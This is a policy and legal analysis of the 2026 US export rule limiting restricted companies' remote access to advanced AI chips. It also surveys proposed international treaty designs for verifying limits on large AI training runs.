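The new control is section 744.24 of the export regulations. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives or will give restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance (TPP) is the US measure of a chip's power, and aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in question. Restricted companies are those that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in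 Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

A subsidiary is restricted if its parent is in China, even if the subsidiary is based elsewhere. This makes Apex, Alibaba's unit in Singapore, a restricted company. The rule also covers chips in foreign-made servers. US export rules normally ignore a small share of American parts in a foreign product, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers cannot rely on that exemption here.

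Suppose a hypothetical cloud company in Finland, Harmaja, orders 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 800 of them to the Dutch subsidiary of a Chinese company. Those 800 chips have about 12.7 million TPP, so the seller needs a licence. The rule's literal wording covers the whole order, because it applies to any advanced chip bound for such a data centre, whoever will use it. If Harmaja planned to rent the subsidiary only 700 chips, or 11.1 million TPP, the seller would not need a licence under this section.

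The limit counts access "to or for" restricted companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) reports that, according to the rule's preamble, this includes access by a customer from an unrestricted country that trains a model for a restricted company, takes part in the training, or provides models to it. So if a Dutch consultancy rents 1,000 H100s from Harmaja to train a model for a bank in Shanghai, the rental counts as access for the bank.

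Providing models is a much broader category than training them. If the consultancy used the same 1,000 chips to run a translation service with one Chinese subscriber among thousands, it would be providing a model to a restricted company. It is unclear how much of the 15.8 million TPP would then count towards the limit.

**Linked data centers.** The rule adds up a customer's access across data centers whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so a provider cannot stay below the limit just by spreading that access over several buildings. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule's definition includes "digitally-linked infrastructure, not just physically-linked infrastructure".

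Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer could not tell whether a provider must also add together the computing power it rents to separate restricted customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rented 500 H100s from Harmaja, each would have access to 7.9 million TPP, for a total of 15.8 million. The preamble doesn't settle the question, because the Bureau of Industry and Security refers in one place to computing for "an entity" and in another to "companies".

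**Later changes of use.** Chips can come under the control long after they arrive. Suppose Harmaja truthfully tells the seller that all its customers are Nordic banks, and a year later rents 800 of the chips to the Chinese company's subsidiary. BIS treats this change as a new "transfer", which requires a licence even though no machine has moved. For the licence requirement, the preamble names the data centre's owner, its operator "or other party making the transfer". This is less clear than the AI Diffusion Rule's instruction that the chip owner should apply. WilmerHale reads the requirement as applying to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it.

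National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that sellers who ship without a licence must tell the recipient about this requirement in writing. Harmaja therefore could not easily claim not to know about the rule.

Whether a seller needs a licence depends on what it knows or is aware is highly probable. Under a note to section 744.24, a seller that wants to show it lacked this knowledge must obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must cover whether any customer is under the "direct or indirect ownership or control" of restricted parties. This wording sets no minimum ownership share. The 2024 draft rule for American clouds also covered control, but its ownership test started at 25%.

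A seller could perhaps satisfy this duty with a description of the checks and a statement that no customer has restricted owners, without seeing a list of names, which would stay with the data centre.

If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the seller must presume that the chips are for a prohibited use until it has resolved the doubt. This is the rule's strongest provision for finding out who rents chips. Many operators in Malaysia have signed confidentiality agreements with their customers, and before the rule they could decline to answer. An operator that still declines risks losing its supply of chips, unless the seller applies for a licence.

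BIS decides licence applications case by case, so it may approve some Chinese customers. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule does not list the factors BIS will consider. No licence exceptions are available unless BIS creates them. BIS can also tell a particular company that it needs a licence for specified shipments because of the risk of misuse.

**Recommender systems.** The licence requirement doesn't apply if the computing is used only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content. This exemption could help a company like ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommending videos. A system that also generates text, images or software does not qualify. The supplier must send BIS a report that, according to Katten, lists the customer, the TPP and the checks carried out.

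The chips in such a cluster could also train a language model, and a provider that cannot read the customer's code would struggle to notice the switch. The exemption is also not entirely certain. The rule's summary grants it without a time limit, but Katten found another passage in the preamble that lets operators serving recommender systems continue for 90 days, after which they need a licence.

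A data centre that was already providing a "significant" volume of computing to restricted companies before 19 November has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain the licence it needs to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that applying by then is not enough. The provision does not define "significant", which presumably means more than 12 million TPP. Legal 500 lists what happens to an operator that applies but does not receive a licence in time as an unresolved question. The stated consequence of not complying is "future export restrictions", which would hurt a provider that wants to expand more than one that already has all its chips.

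### What 12 million TPP amounts to

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in each operation:

$$\text{TPP} = \text{peak trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bit length}$$

An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,832. With 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, but its TPP is the same. The table gives National Law Review's calculation of the number of units that would exceed the limit.

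| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units that exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

To convert the limit into training compute, divide it by the bit length. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5e17 FLOP per second. A cluster just under the limit, at 40% utilisation, therefore performs in one year about

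$$7.5 \times 10^{17} \times 0.4 \times 31{,}536{,}000 \approx 9.5 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

That is slightly below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The cluster would need more than ten years to reach 1e26 FLOP, so nobody could train one of today's largest models on it.

A restricted company could still train a useful model without anyone needing a licence. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, the language model it released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on chips with the H100's arithmetic speed. At that rate, 757 H100s would take about five months. The limit therefore allows enough computing to train a model that was close to the frontier two years ago, and much smaller ones today.

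The conversion works less well for some newer chips. TPP uses whichever number format gives the highest result, and the B300's TPP is high because the chip is fast with 4-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, it is about as fast as a B200. A cluster of 222 B300s, the most that fits under the limit, would perform only about 6.3e24 FLOP a year in 16-bit training. However, a developer that trains with 8-bit numbers could get up to twice the 9.5e24 FLOP a year from its H100s.

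WilmerHale calls the limit notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single recipient import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The two limits are not directly comparable, because the older one applied to chips shipped to a recipient and the new one applies to access by restricted companies. The May 2025 guidance told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The new limit is equivalent to 758 H100s, which draw about half a megawatt at 700 watts each.

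### The older control and its 50% test

BIS also claims that many of these rentals were already illegal. An October 2023 rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any country "for an entity" with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Many companies thought this covered only chips that such an entity would receive. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's response in the preamble to the new rule, that the control "is not, and has never been" limited in this way. BIS interprets "for" to also cover shipments where a restricted company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or is the exclusive or primary remote user of the data centre. A primary user is one with more than 50% of the data centre's total computing.

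The two controls catch different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Older control (more than 50%) | Section 744.24 (more than 12 million TPP) |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s | Applies, at 60% | Does not apply, at 9.5 million |
| A Chinese company rents 49,000 of 100,000 H100s | Does not apply, at 49% | Applies, at 776 million |
| Two unrelated Chinese companies rent 400 H100s each out of 1,000 | Perhaps not, since neither has more than 50% | Unclear; 6.3 million each, 12.7 million together |

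The older control could also be harsher. Katten writes that direct sales to restricted companies generally face a presumption of denial, and BIS might treat a majority tenant the same way, while BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case.

Nvidia's reported condition that cloud companies rent no more than 49% of their capacity to Chinese customers is almost the same as BIS's threshold, but Nvidia's applies to a whole company and BIS's applies to a data centre. A cloud company with 10,000 GPUs at one site and 30,000 at another could make a Chinese developer the exclusive user of the smaller site and still meet Nvidia's condition, because only 25% of its GPUs would serve Chinese customers. Meeting the condition also does not ensure compliance with section 744.24, since a few hundred chips can exceed the new limit at a site of any size. Nvidia cannot see who rents a GPU, so it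 has to rely on what the buyer reports.

BIS's reading of the 2023 rule is open to doubt. Morrison Foerster lists it among the rule's "significant but contestable assertions" about past deployments, and a National Law Review article mocks BIS for announcing a ban that had supposedly been in force for three years without anyone noticing. During that time, Chinese developers rented chips openly, BIS's old advice on cloud computing remained in print, and the May 2025 guidance treated training for Chinese companies as a warning sign rather than a breach. BIS's best argument is that the rule's phrase "for an entity" is broader than "to an entity". A data centre operator that buys chips because a Chinese customer has already signed up for them is, in an ordinary sense, buying them for that customer.

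INF Tech's 32 racks in Jakarta, for example, have about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the limit, so Indosat would need a licence to keep renting them to INF Tech after 17 February. On BIS's reading, the original shipment might also have needed a licence, despite what lawyers thought in 2025. That would be the case if INF Tech was the main user of the data centre, or if it counted as an indirect purchaser because its contract preceded Indosat's order.

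BIS advises companies that broke the older control to disclose the violation voluntarily. To get a licence under section 744.24, an operator has to tell BIS about its restricted customers. If one of them uses more than half of the site, the operator is also reporting what BIS considers an existing violation. Katten recommend talking to a lawyer before disclosing anything.

### Licences and monthly reports for five countries

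A separate part of the rule requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. It threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a worse position in the export-control system, and the companies involved with Entity List designations.

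Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence, as long as the supplier files monthly reports. According to National Law Review, the reports must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. They are due by the first business day of the following month.

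The reports will give BIS a fairly current list of the advanced chips that American companies receive in the five countries. If Microsoft received 5,000 GPUs in Johor in March, for example, BIS would know. It would also learn who rented them only if the term "additional end users" includes cloud customers. In export law, end users have usually been the parties that receive the goods, but BIS now calls a cloud customer a "remote end user" in its explanation of the 50% test. Even if BIS applied that meaning to the reports, a supplier could name only the customers it knew about when the chips arrived.

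The exclusion covers only the destination-based licence requirement. WilmerHale points out that section 744.24 has no exception for data centres that American companies run, so Microsoft would still need a licence to give a restricted company access to more than 12 million TPP in Johor.

Lawyers disagree about how the rule treats the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight describes a new licence requirement for chips that go there, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain approved entities. According to Legal 500, the rule preserves the favourable treatment that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced in July 2026, under which BIS presumes it will approve applications and listed entities need no licence. The official summary supports the second account, because BIS names only the five countries when it describes the new requirement. The practical difference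 is small, since on either account most shipments to the Emirates need a licence and shipments to approved companies do not. The July changes may have moved the Emirates out of the country groups that the older requirement covers. If so, BIS would have had to write the same requirement into the regulations again.

### What BIS would learn about a developer

The rule creates or depends on four kinds of records.

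| Record | Who would hold it | Whom it would identify |
|---|---|---|
| The data centre's customer checks | The data centre, with some information going to the chip seller | The customer and its declared owners |
| Licence application | BIS | The restricted company, if the applicant knows of it |
| Report on a recommender system | BIS | The customer |
| Monthly report for the five countries | BIS | The recipient of the chips, and possibly some customers |

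A licence application is the most useful of these, because it links particular chips to a restricted company and should reach BIS before the work begins. But an application is filed only if somebody admits that the customer is restricted. Below the limit, or if the data centre believes its customer is unrestricted, BIS receives nothing about the customer unless it asks.

Suppose Larkfield, the Dubai shell company from the 2024 example, is a front for a Chinese developer and rents 32,500 H100s from a Norwegian cloud company that owns its chips. The cluster has about 515 million TPP, 43 times the limit. The 2024 draft rule would not have applied, because the provider is foreign and does not resell an American company's cloud service. Section 744.24 does apply, because the computing is "for" a restricted company.

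That is still hard to find out. The Norwegian company would ask Larkfield who owns and controls it, Larkfield would name its five hired shareholders, and the chip seller would receive a summary. If the papers looked convincing, neither company would have knowledge of a prohibited use, and neither would need a licence. Nobody in this chain measures anything or sees the weights. The seller's only real clue would again be that an unknown company was about to spend $350 million. Katten warn of this kind of risk, advising data-centre owners to watch for large dedicated clusters and opaque resellers.

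Sellers' duty to ask about a provider's customers also arises mainly when the provider buys chips, so a provider that bought everything it needed in 2025 has no seller asking. It is still responsible for changes in how its chips are used, but it would have to apply the rule to itself.

Splitting a run among several providers is much harder if the developer rents openly, because the limit is so low. To train with 1e26 FLOP in 90 days, a Chinese developer would need about 43 clusters of 757 H100s at unrelated data centres. Combining so many clusters would make training much less efficient. If the developer succeeded, the clusters might count as "linked data centers" because they would be working as one over a digital network, but each provider would see only its own 757 chips and probably some regular bursts of traffic.

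Morrison Foerster suggests that providers with many sites consider separating the computing for restricted customers from the rest. This is sensible legal advice and should make the records clearer. But such a provider could also cut the links between ten of its sites and give the same Chinese customer 757 H100s at each. No site would exceed the limit, but the customer would have 7,570 chips in total and could reach 1e26 FLOP in a little over a year if it reconnected the sites itself.

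### Chips inside the United States

Chinese developers can avoid the rule by renting chips located in the United States. Section 744.24 covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a chip in an American data centre has been neither exported nor transferred abroad. National Law Review concludes that the rule, as written, does not cover such rentals. Unless another restriction applied, a restricted company could therefore rent 32,500 H100s in the United States from an American cloud company without a licence, but it would need one to rent 758 in Finland.

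An American provider is subject to US law, so the government can order it to hand over records or cut off a customer. Heim and Egan valued rentals for this control. But the government must know that a customer exists before it can use it. Because the 2024 draft rule never took effect, an American provider has no general duty to tell the government about a Chinese customer that trains a large model in the United States.

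The gap may be small in practice, because American cloud companies currently have strong commercial and political reasons to avoid large Chinese training customers. But the gap could grow if Chinese demand moves from Southeast Asia to the few places where no licence is needed.

### BIS's authority and the Remote Access Security Act

BIS's power to do all this is disputed. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control exports, reexports and transfers of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale's lawyers say the rule appears to expand that authority, because BIS now also regulates a service that foreign companies provide to other foreign companies. They add that BIS had pressed Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one.

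BIS can reply that it still regulates chips. Its regulations count a change in an item's end use as a transfer within a country, and export rules have long attached conditions to what a buyer does with American goods. For example, a buyer of machine tools cannot lawfully switch them to making missiles, even if the tools never leave the factory.

This reply is fairly strong for new shipments, where the seller needs permission to send chips to a data centre that will serve a restricted company. It is weaker for chips already abroad. If a Finnish company lawfully owns 2,000 H100s and signs a contract with a new customer, the customer receives only the results of computation over a network. BIS used to advise that this was not an export. The 2018 act also exempts BIS from most of the usual court review of agency rules, so a judge might consider the question only after BIS tries to punish someone.

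The Remote Access Security Act would settle most of the dispute by giving the Commerce Department explicit authority over remote access to controlled technology. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill then went to the Senate and had not become law when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

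The act could protect the existing rule from a challenge, and perhaps also let BIS cover data centres inside the United States. Its stated purpose is to restrict foreign adversaries' remote access, through cloud services, to technologies such as AI chips. That purpose does not depend on where the chips are. BIS would still have to write another rule to use the new power.

### Reactions up to December 2026

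The US government seems to have been divided over the rule. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the announcement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" has been the US government's official term for AI since an executive order in 2026.) WilmerHale interpret this unusual credit as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue the rule at all. If BIS's own staff had doubts, that could affect how strictly the agency enforces the rule and how generously it grants licences.

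Before the rule took effect, Nvidia warned its customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients, as *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reported on 17 November. Nvidia's location requirement for foreign neoclouds followed thirteen days later, but section 744.24 concerns who uses the chips remotely.

Law firms have mostly focused on the cost of compliance. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calls the rule the most significant expansion of advanced-computing controls under the current Trump administration, and expects providers to renegotiate contracts so that customers must disclose who their own customers are. Katten recommends clauses that forbid resale to restricted companies and give the provider rights to audit, suspend and terminate. It extends this advice to lenders, who could make a breach of the export rules grounds for calling in a loan. If lenders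 follow the advice, the finance companies that hold title to many chips will have their own reasons to find out who uses the chips.

Analysts expect American companies to replace some Chinese tenants in Malaysia. These companies have an advantage because they can receive chips without the new destination licence. This advantage may not last, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes recent comments by President Trump about possible restrictions on American companies' data centres abroad.

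## International agreements and chips hosted for others

The United States can influence rentals abroad because most providers want American chips. Under a treaty limiting large training runs, each government would instead police the people, companies and buildings under its own authority. A single run on rented chips can fall under three governments. For example, Montbrac, a hypothetical French developer, might train for 90 days on 10,000 H100s that an American company owns and keeps in a Malaysian company's data centre. France would have authority over the people who decide on the training, the United States over the chip owner, and Malaysia over the site.

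No such treaty exists, but researchers have published detailed designs based on two strategies. One makes the host responsible for every job run on its chips, so the developer's identity matters less. The other compares developers' declarations with hosts' records.

### A draft treaty that starts with the site

The most complete draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 1e24 FLOP and require approval for runs between 1e22 and 1e24. At 40% utilisation, Montbrac's cluster would pass the upper limit in less than three days.

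Each government would have to place every cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents in a declared facility. It would send the coalition's technical body a register of the chips' location, type, number, network connections and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Malaysia would therefore declare Montbrac's chips, but the register would not have to list their owner or tenants.

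Workloads could appear in two sets of declarations. The facility's operator may have to declare what its chips are doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the workloads to check. Governments must also report any run above 1e22 FLOP by an entity in their jurisdiction before it starts, including the code, data and estimated compute. France would have to report Montbrac's run. The draft leaves open whether hosting a run counts as conducting it, so Malaysia might have to report it too. Two reports would be useful, but each government might leave the reporting to the other. As a safeguard, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing.

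Inspectors would monitor the facilities continuously, in person and through cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If the technical body decided that these methods could not establish what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

The draft's commentary discusses a three-country case only when discussing banned research. In its example, a company in one country employs someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each government must stop the part that takes place under its own authority.

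The draft would also create more hosting, because owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into larger data centres run by others and use them remotely.

### Declarations from owners and users

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) offers a framework for checking compliance with many possible rules, from training limits to compulsory safety tests. It covers uses of thousands of advanced chips over several months. Organisations that own or use computing on that scale, including cloud companies, would declare their clusters and how they use them. The American company would declare the 10,000 chips, and Montbrac would declare its training run, including the weights, training data and code.

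The inspectors, who could work for a government or an international body, would then check four things:

- that the declared work really took place as described
- that this work followed the rules
- that the declared clusters did no other large-scale work
- that nobody had large clusters they had not declared.

A developer that wants to cheat will choose whichever check is weakest, so strengthening the other three does little good.

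Under this framework, chips form a cluster only if a single entity controls them, though they may be spread over many sites. Rental makes this definition ambiguous. If Montbrac rented 1,000 chips from each of five providers, it would arguably control one cluster of 5,000. But each provider also controls its own 1,000, which may be too few to require declaration.

Baker and colleagues also suggest using reporting duties to help decide whether a cloud provider or its customer is to blame for a violation. A provider or host government should usually notice a violation sooner than a foreign inspector. If it reports the customer, suspicion falls on the customer, but if it stays silent, it may itself be complicit. This gives hosts a good reason to look for violations. The duty could be unfair to a host that rented out bare-metal machines and had few readings to check, so the treaty would have to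 specify what a host ought to notice.

A third large study, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), compares several kinds of agreement instead of drafting one. Its publisher, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, counts five families of agreements and stresses that each side must be able to prove compliance without revealing its most important secrets. The analysis makes pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics, according to a summary of the same title by IAPS, a policy institute that contributed to the study.

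Work in 2026 has mostly developed parts of these designs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies mechanisms for verification and enforcement. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes logging a whole cluster's traffic at the link between the data centre and the outside world, instead of monitoring each chip or server. This suits hosted chips, because remote tenants have to use that link. Inspectors would still have to compare the log with the declared work.

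### Holding the host responsible

Holding the host responsible for how its chips are used helps mainly by making false names much less useful. If no site may train a model with more than 1e24 FLOP for anyone, an inspector who finds a larger run has found a violation, whether the tenant is Montbrac or a shell company in Dubai. Inspectors also need access only to the site, so the developer's home country doesn't have to cooperate.

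The host can even make large training runs impractical by using slow connections between chips. Scher and colleagues point out that training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than inference does. A site with slow connections could therefore serve finished models but not train large ones. Training methods that communicate less would weaken this control, which is one reason the draft also restricts research into distributed training.

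Limits on individual sites can miss a training run that moves between hosts, because a site that does a quarter of the training may stay within its limit. The draft partly addresses this by giving the technical body the code and data for every monitored run, and saved copies of the model on request. Its staff could use these to add up the training done at each site, as inspectors would with the transcripts in Shavit's scheme. Someone must still trace the model from site to site, even if nobody needs to know who the developer is.

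### Comparing two ledgers

Baker and colleagues' declarations would also allow the second strategy, in which officials match hosts' records with developers'. For example, a treaty might forbid runs above 5e25 FLOP. Every quarter, hosts would report how they used all their chips, and developers would report any use above 100,000 chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip used for one day. The Malaysian site's 30,000 H100s would provide 2.7 million chip-days in 90 days.

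| User | Host's ledger (chip-days) | Developers' ledger (chip-days) | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montbrac | 900,000 | 900,000 | 0 |
| A Korean developer | 540,000 | 540,000 | 0 |
| A reseller | 540,000 | 360,000, from one of its customers | 180,000 |
| Nobody (idle or under repair) | 720,000 | None | Not applicable |

The reseller's unmatched 180,000 chip-days amount to about 6.2e24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. They may have gone to dozens of small customers that had nothing to report, or to one large customer that should have reported but didn't. The officials would ask the reseller for its customer list.

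The next table shows what happens when somebody makes a false entry or leaves one out.

| Deception | Host's ledger | Developers' ledger | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montbrac hides its run | 900,000 for Montbrac | Nothing | The host's unmatched entry |
| The host lists Montbrac's chips as idle | 900,000 more idle | 900,000 from Montbrac | Montbrac's unmatched entry |
| The host rents Montbrac chips that are not on the register | Nothing | 900,000 from Montbrac | Montbrac's unmatched entry |
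| Montbrac declares its training as inference | 900,000 | 900,000 | Measurements, or a rerun of the declared work |
| Montbrac is a front for another developer | 900,000 for Montbrac | 900,000 from Montbrac | An investigation of who gives the orders and receives the weights |
| Montbrac secretly uses the "idle" chips with the host's help | 720,000 idle | Nothing | A power meter or a site visit |
| Montbrac secretly uses unregistered chips with the host's help | Nothing | Nothing | Intelligence or a whistleblower |

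Matching exposes the first three deceptions because one side tells the truth, but it cannot expose the last two, in which both sides leave out the same chips. Montbrac could combine the 8,000 "idle" chips with its declared 10,000 to train a single model with about 5.5e25 FLOP, which is over the limit. At 700 watts each, the 8,000 chips could draw up to 5.6 megawatts, far more than if they were idle, so a power meter that the host cannot tamper with would be the obvious remedy.

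Ledgers can match perfectly and still hide a violation. If Montbrac used 10,000 chips at each of three sites for one large run but declared three separate models, all the chip-days would match. Officials would need the training records to find out that there was only one model.

Montbrac could also understate its efficiency. It might report that its 900,000 chip-days achieved 20% utilisation and produced a run of 1.5e25 FLOP. Utilisation of 20% is within the normal range, but if the real figure was 40%, Montbrac would have had another 1.5e25 FLOP for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues propose using physical measurements to check whether declared work appears suspiciously slow or uses too much power. They list calculating the best achievable utilisation for a given job as an unsolved research problem.

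Renting helps inspectors catch a hidden training run by comparing companies' records. The host and the developer would have to agree on a lie, and the American chip owner may have bills that contradict it. A company like Google would keep both the host's and the developer's records itself, so inspectors would have to rely on measurements and access to the site.

The two strategies work better together because host inspection can catch a training run when the tenant and developer both use false names, while a central ledger can add up computing done at several sites. Getting hosts and tenants to provide the information at all is the harder problem.

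### Secrets and shared clusters

Hosts and tenants keep secrets from each other as well as from inspectors. Since a host may also be a competitor, it would be safer for the host to declare only chips and hours, and for the tenant, Montbrac, to declare the contents of its run directly to the inspectors.

Baker and colleagues propose "trusted clusters" for checking such declarations. The inspectors would supply and operate the machines, and the inspected party would control what information left the room. If the chips were rented, the treaty would have to specify whether the host or the customer had that control. Montbrac would probably insist on using its own staff, since it would hardly want the host to guard a room that contained its model.

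The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues offers less protection to companies from third countries. Its technical body may review code and data on site, and inspectors cannot remove storage devices. But the body must give the American and Chinese governments all the information it receives or generates. A French developer would have good reason to object, since its main competitors are American and Chinese.

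The draft makes it easier for a host's employees to report a tenant. It voids contract terms, including confidentiality agreements, that would stop people from disclosing violations, and it offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. That would help in countries like Malaysia, where many data-centre operators have promised their customers confidentiality.

In a shared cluster, a log of all traffic at the data centre's outside link combines every tenant's activity, and inspectors need the host's own records to separate it. If one tenant's work can't be verified, the rule on switching off chips might also affect other tenants. The host could avoid this by giving each large tenant its own machines and network, but it could then move chips between customers less easily.

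Hosts can also mislabel work on a shared cluster. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* includes recordings of a chip that is supposed to be serving a finished model but is secretly training for some of the time. The recordings come from a single H200, while a real host would have thousands of chips and many tenants.

### Hosts outside the treaty

Verification is much harder when the country hosting the chips is outside the treaty than when the developer's home country is. If Montbrac's home country had not joined but Malaysia had, inspectors could still monitor the chips in Malaysia. Scher and colleagues would let customers from non-member countries rent chips in member countries, because the monitoring would cover their work too. They add that members could ban these rentals if necessary.

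If France had joined the treaty but the host country had not, France would still have to prevent or report forbidden runs by French companies. But inspectors could not enter the data centre, and officials would have no ledger from the host to compare with Montbrac's declaration. Someone who wanted to break the rules would therefore choose this arrangement. Baker and colleagues want commitments from every country that hosts large amounts of AI computing, because such a country could misuse the chips itself or rent them to a treaty member.

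Members would have some influence over these countries. Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep chips in cooperative countries, and diplomacy or sanctions to bring in the rest. Under the draft treaty, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. Non-members would keep the chips they already had, but those chips would become less important as they aged, since Scher and colleagues put a chip's typical life at only a few years. Refusing sales would also work only if members controlled nearly all chip production. That is plausible today, because Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, but China is building its own supply chain.

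### Chips that nobody declares

A country could join the treaty and still hide chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find data centres with 100,000 H100 equivalents, and can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about data centres with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. By that estimate, agencies would probably find a hidden site large enough for Montbrac's run, but might miss five sites of 2,000 chips each.

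*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether cameras or sensors for heat and sound could detect data centres hidden under the sea. It notes that nobody yet knows whether such sites could hold enough chips to train a frontier model. Hiding chips in an undeclared hall of an ordinary data centre seems simpler, because the host would already have power, cooling and paying tenants there, and could show inspectors only the declared halls.

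To find hidden chips, Baker and colleagues suggest choosing chips at random and checking their locations and owners, from manufacture until destruction. The draft treaty would have the coalition track all new AI chips from production to installation, and require 14 days' notice before anyone moves a chip. It also allows challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. In those 24 hours, a tenant could easily stop a job and delete its files, but would struggle to remove thousands of chips unseen, because officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it.

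Each challenge inspection needs the consent of the coalition's executive council, which at first consists only of the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory or in a friendly country that hosts its developers.

### How soon inspectors could start

The parts of these designs that depend on people are the closest to ready. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work to provide some assurance with little preparation, but describe the effectiveness of all three as unclear. Whistleblowing, for example, works only if somebody involved is willing to talk, and a host may be able to run a hidden cluster with a few loyal employees.

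Technical checks are further from being ready. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around monitoring on or next to chips until researchers make substantial progress. Even the security features already in chips may not be reliable. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technology for confidential computing and related protections. If the features in existing chips prove inadequate, replacing the chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. External sensors and network monitors could avoid this expense because inspectors could add them to existing machines, but these devices also need development and testing.

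Drawing on a 2024 study, Scher and colleagues expect that monitoring in chips would take two to five years to develop if it had to withstand a capable state that feared being caught. Less secure versions might be ready within months. They think retrofitting existing chips would then take another one or two years, provided that officials had already located the chips. Until then, Scher and colleagues would keep inspectors on site or have the chips switched off.

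The host-based strategy is therefore more practical at first. Inspectors can count machines, read power meters and examine a host's contracts without waiting for new chips. They cannot yet check a developer's declaration thoroughly while keeping the developer's model secret from a rival government. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic about new tools that would protect such secrets, but governments would first have to want them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes strong political support, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to adopt their draft.

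### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit training. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. Both describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, although Washington calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. Neither statement on the dialogue mentions chip registers, training limits or inspections.

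The governments also left the incident channel vague at first, without specifying which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected notification arrangements but not comprehensive AI rules. One of them, former US National Security Council official Chris McGuire, thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most that current relations allow.

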